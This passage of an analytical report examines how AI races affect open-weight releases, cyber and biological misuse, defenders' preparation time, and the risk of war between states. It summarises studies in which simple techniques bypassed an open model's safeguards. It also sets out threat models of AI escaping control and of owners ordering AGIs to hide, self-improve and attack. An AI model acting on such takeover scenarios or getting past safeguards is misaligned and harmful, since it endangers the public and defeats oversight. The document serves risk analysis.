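A company that is behind and can't win customers on quality may give its model away instead. If other companies build products on the free model, the leader may have to cut its prices, leaving it less money for the next model. Racing causes some of these releases, since a company with no rival has nobody to undercut. National rivalry can have the same effect. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on December 1, 2026, and pitched the model as an American alternative to Chinese ones, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*. Other releases have nothing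 to do with racing. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and published its weights, data and code. Whatever the motive, a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Price cuts come mostly from ordinary competition, and a race only hastens them. They matter because an attack that usually fails can still be profitable if each attempt is cheap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. With two Chinese open-weight models, it cost an estimated $46 (Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2) and $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro). An attacker with $10,000 could afford about 118 attempts with Claude or 8,400 with DeepSeek's model,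 though DeepSeek's model was less capable.

A developer can also copy much of what a rival's model does without seeing its weights. In a process called distillation, it sends the model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Distillation would save money in any market, so racing hastens it but is not its only cause. OpenAI hid the step-by-step reasoning of an early reasoning model partly to make distillation harder, although Pachocki writes that keeping the reasoning useful for monitoring was the bigger reason.

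Competitors, states and major terrorist groups might also try to steal a model's weights. Spies would want frontier models even without a race, but a race makes the models more valuable and discourages whoever is ahead from spending months on security. A state that steals a model to catch up will probably keep it secret, so the theft may add only one more owner.

Racing can cause a developer to release a model before its safeguards work, because safeguards take time to build even when alignment doesn't. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models.

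Fasano and colleagues work with Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports large differences in safety practice between developers and countries, and no common standard for deciding when to release a model openly. None of this shows that Zhipu skimped on safeguards because it feared a rival, since it may have cared less about misuse.

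### How long defenders have

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

Toner, a former OpenAI board member, proposes using this time well instead of trying to stop the spread permanently. A government can keep track of the few developers at the frontier, because frontier models need enormous computing clusters. But keeping everyone from reaching a given capability gets harder every year as the cost of reaching it falls. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025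 finding that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year or less.

The usual measure of the buffer is how far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first scored at least as high as an open-weight model on an index of general ability to when the open-weight model's weights became public. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. By December 3 no open-weight model had done better, so the best of them was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

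For anyone preparing against what Kimi K3.1 Pro can do, 64 days is the better estimate of the buffer. But a general score may hide large differences between skills, and developers may have had equally good models in private for some time before September. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) measured the lag every day from January to May 2026, counting an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one was significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, so even six months may be too low.

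For hacking, the lag seems to be longer. AISI gave models 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks to attack. One network requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the networks. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) came out in October, so the evidence that the gap is steadily shrinking is weak.

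Open models lag the best closed models by 5.7 months, according to a Lyptus Research study reported by The Decoder. The study also found that the length of hacking task AI can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models can manage attacks about half as long as the best closed models can. The US standards agency NIST (2026) reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July, completed AISI's 32-step attack in one attempt out of ten, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. The simulated network has no active defenders and contains a deliberate path for the attacker, so a well-run company would be harder to break into.

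### Three months of exposure

Suppose a capability spreads to attackers nine months after it first appears, and defenders need 12 months to prepare. Attackers then have three months in which the capability is available and the defences are not ready. A race can lengthen this period, and a staged release, in which trusted defenders get the model first, can shorten it. Assume that a race cuts the nine months to five, and that early access to the model lets defenders finish in eight months instead of 12:

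| Situation | Capability spreads after | Defenders need | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No race | 9 months | 12 months | 3 |
| Race | 5 months | 12 months | 7 |
| Race, with weak safeguards on the first model | 0 months | 12 months | 12 |
| Race, with staged release | 5 months | 8 months | 3 |
| No race, with staged release | 9 months | 8 months | 0 |

A staged release may also delay the followers, who can't distil a model they can't use. If that delayed them by two months in the race, the exposure would fall from three months to one. But a staged release costs the leader sales, and a leader only two months ahead may have lost its lead by the time it opens the model to everyone.

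Defenders in a race would also have to prepare for several capabilities at once, and Toner thinks the strategy could fail if AI advances that fast. Forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier is the other way to lengthen the buffer, and it requires no agreement between rivals.

### Mythos Preview and the PHP flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic tried a staged release of Claude Mythos Preview, by its account the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks that use a flaw in software) entirely on its own. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into one score and found the model about seven months ahead of the previous trend. Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that the number of publicly disclosed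 vulnerabilities had jumped after Mythos.

In late September, about five months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues wrote that similarly capable models had arrived, citing GLM-5.3. If Mythos was seven months ahead of trend, and open models usually trail by another four to seven months, an open model should have taken about a year to match it. Either open developers have sped up a lot or GLM-5.3 is somewhat weaker than Mythos.

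Even after 10,000 flaws are found, someone has to write each fix, and users have to install it. A published fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw is. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits after the fixes were public but before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Software companies used to have more time to send out an update. In early September, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that time was running out to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

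In October 2026 there was a large test of how fast people could install a fix. PHP is a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models to check its code found and reported two critical flaws, and PHP shipped emergency fixes on October 21, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites, as TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) recounts. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported on October 26 that attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but that nobody had yet reported mass attacks.

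Defenders with frontier models acted before attackers did, and the known damage was small. But that outcome depended on organisations reacting within days, and many smaller websites have nobody to do that.

In November 2026 Anthropic paused general releases while it improved its misuse classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Pausing releases protects the public from misuse of Anthropic's own models but can do little about misuse of a rival's. If an open-weight follower is 64 days behind, the same capability could be available without classifiers by the end of a two-month pause.

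### Whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology

Amodei expects that biological risks may soon follow the cyber risks. Experiments on this have mostly compared people who have a language model and the internet with people who have only the internet.

RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024) had small teams plan a hypothetical attack, and experts then judged whether the plans could work. Access to a language model made no statistically significant difference to the plans' viability. Newer models help more with written problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those without.

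It is less clear that AI helps novices do the laboratory work itself. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it. However, the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Only four or five people in each group completed the core set, which is too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

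The trial suggests that practical skill was still a serious obstacle in mid-2025. It provides little evidence about the far more capable models of late 2026, or about people who already have some training. Toner argued in 2025 that the buffer for this capability had already begun, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

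### What decides whether attackers or defenders gain

In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, so a model that helps one helps the other. But an attacker needs only one flaw that nobody has fixed. If defenders have fixed 90% of the flaws that a model can find, and an attacker later uses a similar model to find ten at random, the chance that at least one is still unfixed is about 65%. If defenders have fixed 99%, the chance is about 10%. A head start therefore helps defenders much more if they can use it to fix nearly all the flaws.

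Defenders have some advantages. A software company can copy a fix to a million computers almost for free, and each fix leaves fewer flaws to find. Better AI may favour defenders over a long enough period, although new software brings new flaws and old machines in hospitals and power stations may never get an update. A developer with more computing power than an attacker can also run more copies of the same model.

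Biology is less favourable to defenders, because they can't send out a fix for the human body. They have to develop, test, manufacture and distribute a treatment or vaccine. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a slightly weaker model. Attackers' need for materials and laboratory skill helps defenders, as do many measures that need no advanced AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and watching for unusual outbreaks.

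A race therefore affects software and biological defense differently. If software defenders need 12 months, cutting the buffer from nine months to five more than doubles the time they are exposed, from three months to seven. If biological defenders need five years, the same cut increases it only from 51 months to 55. Keeping the worst biological capabilities out of open-weight models for years would do much more good than gaining a few months, but it would require many more developers to cooperate.

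### The defensive case for speed

Pachocki thinks the best argument for moving quickly to much more capable models is that the world needs them to defend against other AI. Defenders would use them to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents as they act and invent new kinds of protection. He also thinks there is now a narrow window for using the best models to tighten the security of critical systems. If alignment cost nothing, defenders could also give these models access to sensitive networks without worrying that the models might turn against them.

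Defenders benefit from having a model before attackers do, and getting it to everyone earlier doesn't give them that head start. Whether a faster leader helps defenders therefore depends on whether its progress also speeds up the attackers. If a hostile group will reach a capability in month 12 whatever anyone else does, a friendly developer that reaches it in month 6 gives defenders a six-month head start. Slowing down and reaching it in month 10 would reduce that to two months.

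Now suppose the hostile group has to distill or steal the leader's model and is always six months behind. If the leader slows down and reaches the capability in month 10, the group reaches it in month 16. Defenders still have six months with the new model, and they get four extra months for work that doesn't require it, such as replacing old hospital computers.

Real followers are in between, since they do their own research and also learn from the leader. The more they do alone, the stronger the case for speed. Pachocki doesn't extend the argument to an all-out race and warns that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

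A related argument is that open weights help defenders. A staged release helps only the organisations the developer trusts, and exclusive access gives its holders power over everyone else. Anyone can use an open model, and a company can run one without sending confidential code to a supplier. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

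Henry Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do. Both views may be right, but about different defenders. Early openness helps a technology company that can use an open model the day it comes out, while a hospital that needs a year to replace its systems would gain more from a delay. *Beyond the Binary* proposes a compromise that bases each model's degree of openness on a rigorous assessment of its risks.

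### Many obedient systems with many owners

If alignment cost nothing and capabilities kept spreading, a great many people might eventually own AI systems that could improve themselves. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a LessWrong post from 2024, argues that such a world would be unstable:

1. The first AGIs will probably follow their owners' orders, because this is easier to build than value alignment and the people in charge like power.
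2. If progress is gradual, no owner can easily stop others from building AGI. Trying to do so could mean sabotage and perhaps nuclear war.
3. AGI therefore spreads, and it becomes able to improve itself.
4. An owner could order an AGI to hide, build factories, improve itself and attack once it is strong enough. Whoever does this first probably wins.
5. Even peaceful owners then have a reason to strike first, and sooner or later one will.

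The risk of such an attack grows with the number of owners. If each owner had a 0.1% chance per year of ordering one, the chance that at least one would do so within a year would be about 0.9% with nine owners and 63% with a thousand. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and the world has survived this so far. The post concludes that a handful of governments with superintelligent systems might also survive for a while, but not indefinitely without better ways to cooperate.

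Step 4 is the weakest. Self-improvement requires chips, energy and factories, which are hard to hide from neighbours who have AGIs of their own, and together those neighbours would have far more resources than one attacker. According to the post, though, the attacker will choose a weapon that is hard to defend against. Biological weapons may fit that description, but a weapon that kills indiscriminately is a poor way to take over a world that the attacker wants to live in. Deterrence might work on owners who only want to rule, but not on people who want destruction for its own sake. Those people wouldn't need a self-improving AGI if an ordinary open-weight model were enough.

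Bostrom makes the more general argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, if anybody could make a nuclear bomb from household materials, a few people would do so, and cities could not survive. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make such devastation extremely likely unless the world gets much better at preventing individuals and states from causing it. Bostrom leaves open whether this is true but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

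The urn metaphor leaves out how one invention, such as a vaccine or a security fix, can make an earlier one less dangerous. The hypothesis is also hard to test, because we would expect a long run without a black ball whether or not it is true. The remedy could also do more harm than the danger it is meant to prevent. Bostrom considers constant surveillance of everyone as one way to stop individuals from using a dangerous invention, and acknowledges that it could help a despot. Obedient AI would make that surveillance cheap. Toner's objection to permanent nonproliferation applies here too, since the surveillance has to become more invasive as the dangerous capability gets cheaper.

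A patient civilisation could also draw a black ball, but a race speeds up the draws and shortens the time a technology takes to spread from its first owner to its thousandth. While a technology has only a few owners, they could still agree on limits and check on one another, though rival governments would have to trust each other with the most powerful technology they have.

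## Rivalry between states and the risk of war

Rival governments find it hard to trust each other even when none of them wants a war. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained why in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe. They respond by protecting themselves, and all of them can end up less safe. Suppose the United States trains a model to find flaws in the software that runs its power grid. The same model can find flaws in China's grid. Chinese officials can't tell whether anyone plans to use it that way, so they train one too, which gives American officials a new reason to worry.

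Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when attacking is easier than defending and when a weapon looks the same whether it is meant for attack or defense. A general-purpose model can be used for both. It is less certain whether AI makes attacking easier, and the answer probably differs between software and biology. Free alignment changes neither condition, and a model that obeys its own government perfectly is still a threat to other governments.

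### Why states fight when they could make a deal

War is expensive, so two states should always be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to find one.

Rival states may disagree about who would win a war, and each has an incentive to exaggerate its strength. Suppose that a leader in AI and its rival both want a prize worth 1, and that a war would do damage worth 0.1 to each of them. If the leader thinks it would win with probability 0.8, it expects 0.7 from fighting and won't accept less. If the rival puts the leader's chance at 0.5, it expects 0.4 from fighting and won't accept less. Their minimum demands add up to 1.1, which is more than the prize is worth.

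AI makes such disagreements more likely. Rendall and colleagues point out that people can't count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that they often misjudge its capabilities. A state might also enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. Proving strength is difficult too, because a state that shows it can break into a network also shows the other side what to fix.

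States can also fail to make a deal when they agree about their strength, because a state that is growing stronger can't bind itself not to use its later strength. Fearon called this a commitment problem, and Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power can produce it in many different settings. With the same prize and the same costs, it works like this:

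1. The leader would win a war today with probability 0.5. If the rival attacks now, it expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.
2. The leader's AI will soon raise that probability to 0.8. The leader could then get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting, so it won't accept less in a bargain.
3. That leaves at most 0.3 for the rival.
4. Since 0.4 is more than 0.3, the rival attacks today.

In a preventive war, a state attacks now because it expects its opponent to be stronger later. Suppose the state that is behind in an AI race attacks the leader for this reason, and each ends up with 0.4, although they had 1 to share. The leader would much rather promise its rival 0.45 and keep 0.55. But once its AI is ready, the leader can get 0.7, and nobody can make it keep the promise. Even if the leader's current government is sincere, the rival has to worry that the next one will break the promise.

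In general, the rival attacks if the leader's chance of winning will rise by more than the two sides' combined losses from war. Here the chance rises by 0.3 and the combined losses are 0.2.

This assumes that the leader can't give the rival enough in advance to make up the difference. If the leader later settled for the least it would accept, a transfer of 0.1 today would be enough. If it later took as much as it could, the rival would get only 0.1 from that bargain and would want 0.3 today. Either way, the leader would finish with 0.6, which is better than the 0.4 it gets from a war, so it should be willing to make the transfer. The difficulty is finding something that valuable to hand over irrevocably. The AI itself might qualify, but sharing it would end the leader's lead.

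### Sudden and gradual shifts

A state can pay more of the price of peace if its strength grows slowly. Suppose the prize pays out a tenth of its value this year, and each later payout counts for 90% as much as the one before. The leader lets the rival have every payout while its own chance of winning rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.8, and then takes the 0.7 share that it could get by fighting. The rival's choice depends on how long the rise takes:

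| Time for the leader to rise from 0.5 to 0.8 | Rival gets by waiting | Rival gets by attacking now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.37 | 0.4 |
| 2 years | 0.43 | 0.4 |
| 3 years | 0.49 | 0.4 |

If the leader's rise takes one year, the rival attacks even after the leader has conceded everything it can. Concessions can prevent the attack if the rise takes two years or more. Postponing a one-year rise wouldn't help, because the rival could accept concessions in the meantime and attack just before the rise began.

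A race makes war more likely if it makes power shift faster, but not if it only makes the same shift start earlier. It may also shorten leads, which would reduce the risk, because a rival that expects to catch up in two months has less reason to attack than one that expects to stay behind. The danger is probably greatest when two states are nearly equal until automated research gives one of them a growing lead.

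A state that developed superintelligence would frighten its rivals even if it weren't racing anyone. Racing adds haste, secrecy and a public argument that the goal is to dominate. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2024 essay in which Amodei proposed that democracies use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese or Russian official who read that would have good reason to worry, whatever Amodei intended.

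### When reliable AI makes war more likely

In the example, the leader's AI is certain to work. Suppose instead that it has an even chance of failing harmlessly, perhaps because commanders can't get it to follow orders and so leave it switched off. The expected rise in the leader's chance of winning is then 0.15, which is less than the combined costs of war. By waiting, the rival can get up to 0.3 if the AI works and up to 0.6 if it fails. That averages 0.45, more than the 0.4 it gets by attacking, so peace is possible. The rival attacks only if the AI's chance of working is above two-thirds.

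Being able to align AI without sacrificing anything removes one important reason military AI might fail, so a rival state that would otherwise have waited may attack.

But fear of misaligned AI can prompt an attack. Suppose AI will raise the leader's chance of winning only to 0.65, which would not by itself make the rival attack, but there is a 20% chance that the AI escapes control and leaves both states with nothing. The most the rival can expect from waiting falls from 0.45 to 0.36, so it attacks. Any probability of disaster above about 11% would have the same effect. Yudkowsky proposed something similar in *Time* magazine in 2023, writing that states that had agreed to stop AI development should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

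| Leader's later chance of winning | What might go wrong with its AI | Most the rival can expect by waiting | Does the rival attack for 0.4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Nothing | 0.3 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 50% chance that it fails harmlessly | 0.45 | Not if they can agree |
| 0.65 | Nothing | 0.45 | Not if they can agree |
| 0.65 | 20% chance of a disaster for both | 0.36 | Yes |

The effect of free alignment therefore depends on which failure governments expect. Making AI reliable raises the risk of war if they expect it to be unreliable but harmless, while making it safe removes a reason to attack if they expect it to escape human control.

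The two fears also differ in how easily diplomats could deal with them. A leading state that believed in a 20% chance of disaster would have its own reasons to stop, and a rival with good evidence might persuade it of the danger. But no evidence will persuade a leading state that being stronger is bad for it. Alignment that costs nothing would therefore remove the cause of war that talks could most easily settle, and leave the one that could be settled only by a promise nobody can enforce.

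### AI that could keep a promise

Advanced AI might make that promise enforceable. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could help states monitor arms-control agreements and might let them make binding commitments. In the example, a leader that could bind itself to give the rival 0.45 would avoid the war. It might bind itself by putting its weapons, or the chips that run its AI, under the control of a system that refuses any order to break the treaty.

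For this, the system would need value alignment or loyalty to the treaty, because a system with only intent alignment would help its owner break it. The rival would also have to be able to inspect the system for hidden loyalties and be sure that the leader couldn't replace it. None of this looks achievable soon, and the inspection might expose secrets that the leader wants to keep. Still, the possibility of such a system is probably the best reason to think that progress in alignment could eventually make war less likely.

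### What remains of two warnings

Katzke and Futerman wrote *The Manhattan Trap* against people who want the United States to race to superintelligence. They accept those people's assumptions and argue that the same assumptions make racing a bad idea. Racing makes sense only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. For that, the advantage has to arrive suddenly, or other states would keep pace, and it has to overcome nuclear deterrence. But a state that could lose its nuclear deterrent has a strong reason to strike data centres or chip factories before the project is finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a racing state to avoid that risk:

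- Its rivals don't understand what superintelligence could do. In that case they aren't racing, and there is no need to race them.
- Its rivals don't know how far the project has got. This is unlikely when the project needs enormous data centres and thousands of people.
- Its rivals think they will win. Then the race is close, and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

The leader in an AI race gains little by hurrying if rivals can steal its research through spying, but rivals who can't steal it have more reason to attack.

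Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states face a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, each state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will. They therefore think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

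Free alignment would weaken this result, as in the restraint game. If it raised the value of racing alone to 8 and of mutual racing to 4, each state would need to be 67% confident that the other would not race.

Katzke and Futerman also think that states could agree to limit superintelligence projects, even though they could probably never limit military AI in general. Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a state is complying without exposing its defences. This is nearly impossible with ordinary AI, since civilian and military systems look alike and armies use them everywhere. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to stand out because it would need the largest data centres. This argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now, because the companies closest to superintelligence in 2026 also sell products to the public and to armed forces, and inspectors couldn't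 easily separate work on those products from work on superintelligence.

Of the dangers that Katzke and Futerman and Rendall and colleagues name, free alignment removes only one:

| Danger | Who names it | If alignment is free |
|---|---|---|
| A rival gets there first | Rendall and colleagues | Remains, and the rival's AI works better |
| War between great powers | Both papers | Remains, and may become more or less likely |
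| Humans lose control of AI | Both papers | Disappears by assumption |
| The winner's own democracy fails | Katzke and Futerman | Remains, because obedient AI serves whoever controls it |

A race can lead to war without a deliberate preventive attack. Rendall and colleagues worry that faster development of military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A government might then let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system for automating launch decisions. The idea might appeal most to weaker states that are falling behind. Free alignment would make handing over the decision more tempting, because a commander would no longer fear that the system might disobey. But an obedient system can still misread a radar signal or act on false data planted by an enemy.

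AI might also find an opponent's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make an impenetrable missile defence. Either would leave the opponent unable to retaliate. Fearon doubts this will happen, because states could respond with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unjustified fear of losing the ability to retaliate could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

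### Whether nuclear powers would attack

The states most likely to lead in AI have nuclear weapons, so a war between them could do far more than 0.1 of damage to each. If the damage to each side equalled half the value of the prize, the total would be 1, and no shift in power would be large enough to make an attack worthwhile.

An attacker would therefore have to believe the fighting would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman think a state might believe this about a cyberattack, a conventional strike on data centres or even a small nuclear strike. Suppose a limited attack costs each side 0.05 but could escalate to a nuclear war that costs each side 1. With a shift of 0.3, attacking makes sense only if the chance of escalation is below about 11%. If a nuclear war is ten times as bad as losing the prize, the chance has to be below 1%.

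Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They cite Burdette and Demelash's 2025 RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on this point. They also think that governments are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they experience it, and that an attack might not destroy the rival's programme.

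But they don't rule it out. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a state might take that risk again if its rival's AI were obviously improving itself very quickly. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. China and the United States already dispute its status, and a crisis there could turn into a war in which AI was only one of the causes.

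### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposes using the threat of attack to keep the peace. Under this form of deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI. They could begin by spying on the project, then corrupt its training runs or hack its power supply, and bomb its data centres if nothing else worked. A state that expects this doesn't make a bid because it would gain nothing.

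The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, which nobody could mistake for something else. But a state has to sabotage its rival before the rival succeeds, while the evidence is still ambiguous. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney reach the conclusion in the title of their response, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025).

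A state would first have to know how far its rival had got. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't show what is running in it, and a better algorithm might leave no visible trace. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the rival is making a bid for dominance, and that spies detect 90% of real bids but raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Only about 32% of alarms would then be genuine, so a state that attacked after every alarm would usually hit an ordinary project.

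The states would also need to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. Companies improve their models every few weeks, and no single step separates a better commercial product from a system that could dominate the world. A state with a low threshold for sabotage would constantly sabotage its rival, while one with a high threshold might act too late, especially if automated research suddenly sped up.

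Sabotage could also lead to the war it is supposed to prevent. The victim might treat a cyberattack on its power stations as an act of war. It might also put its data centres underground, spread them out and work in secret, which would make the next alarm harder to interpret. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate and build data centres away from cities. These measures would help limit the damage but would not show a state how close its rival is.

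Sabotage's one remaining advantage over war is that it is cheaper. In the worked example, a rival that could cancel the leader's gain by corrupting a training run would have no reason to invade. If sabotage worked reliably and nobody retaliated, both states would stay at 0.5. The critics' objections are mostly reasons to doubt that these two conditions would hold.

### Attacking on suspicion

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that better information can prevent a preventive war. In the worked example, the leader's strength grows whatever it does, but states usually have to decide to build a new weapon. If the leader knew that its rival would see the project and attack, it would expect 0.4 from going ahead, but it could keep about half the prize by not starting. It therefore wouldn't start, and there would be no war.

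War becomes likely when the rival might not detect the project. A leader that finishes the project in secret can get at least 0.7, and with these numbers it should try if the chance of discovery is below two-thirds. The rival knows this, so it may attack on suspicion, and the suspicion may be wrong. Debs and Monteiro apply this to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States feared that Iraq had hidden weapons programmes, but the invaders found no stockpiles of the weapons they were looking for.

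The argument needs some changes for AI, which companies develop to make money. A government can decide not to build a nuclear bomb without hurting its economy, but a state leading in AI would lose a great deal by stopping, so even a credible threat might not deter it. If that state doesn't think of its AI as a weapon, it also may not notice that its rival does.

Secrecy is one of the clearest ways that racing makes war more likely. A state in a race has more reason to hide its progress, because rivals could copy it. But the secrecy also keeps rivals from seeing when they have nothing to fear.

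### What happened in simulation games

Nobody has seen a race to superintelligence reach its end, but people have simulated such races in a role-playing exercise called *Intelligence Rising*. Teams act as governments and AI companies, decide what to develop, and negotiate with one another as the technology advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) draws on the experience of people who had run 43 of these games over four years.

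According to Katzke and Futerman, teams of players that were behind in the AI race regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think a state in that position would probably feel justified in attacking unless a treaty already protected its autonomy, because it could otherwise see the leader's use of transformative AI as a threat to its existence. The players also often reached international agreements, though these didn't always hold.

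These games are weak evidence about real governments. The organisers reported patterns they noticed, but didn't compare games with a race to games without one. The scenario assumes that transformative AI is coming, so players can't make the mistake of ignoring it. They also lose nothing if they start a nuclear war. The games are more useful for showing what people might fight about. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the threat of domination by another state, which would be just as frightening if the AI were perfectly obedient.

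### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Most of these arguments assume that the United States and China both want superintelligence and understand what it could do. *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) disputes this. It concludes, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe the story, but it also benefits the technology industry, because fear of China helps the industry argue against regulation.

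Rendall and colleagues find some support for this in how the US and Chinese governments behave. Neither has imposed the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded nuclear weapons. China doesn't talk in public as though it were trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government in an all-out race would be very unlikely to do.

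The evidence from chips has become more mixed. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that China has ordered few H200s. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks this is because China is trying to build its own chips, though he says it is "probably many years behind". The low orders could mean that China isn't desperate to reach superintelligence first, since a country that was would presumably buy every good chip it could. They could also mean that China expects its supply to be cut off and so prefers to build its own.

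The quality of Chinese models doesn't show whether China's government is racing. Chinese developers are only months behind the leaders, but ordinary commercial competition could explain that. A government that was racing in secret would also try to hide it.

China could have a reason to attack even if it isn't racing. In the worked example, a rival that isn't building anything attacks because the leader is about to become much stronger. A state that was far behind and had no plan to catch up would have the most to fear. If Chinese leaders think superintelligence is a fantasy, they have no reason to race or to attack. But American officials who keep saying that the winner will dominate the world may persuade them otherwise, and Rendall and colleagues warn that this could push China into the race.

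An American advantage would also have to be both sudden and visible to provoke an attack:

- If it is gradual, China can catch up or bargain.
- If it is sudden but hidden, China won't know in time. That might avoid a war, but it could leave one country able to dominate the others.
- If it is sudden and China can see it coming, the commitment problem applies in full.

At the end of 2026, the advantage is fairly visible, because companies release their models to the public, but it is not sudden, and the best Chinese models catch up within months. A preventive war over AI therefore seems unlikely for now. That could change quickly if automated research gave one country a lead that kept growing, and other governments might learn of it from spies rather than from a product launch.

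### The talks of autumn 2026

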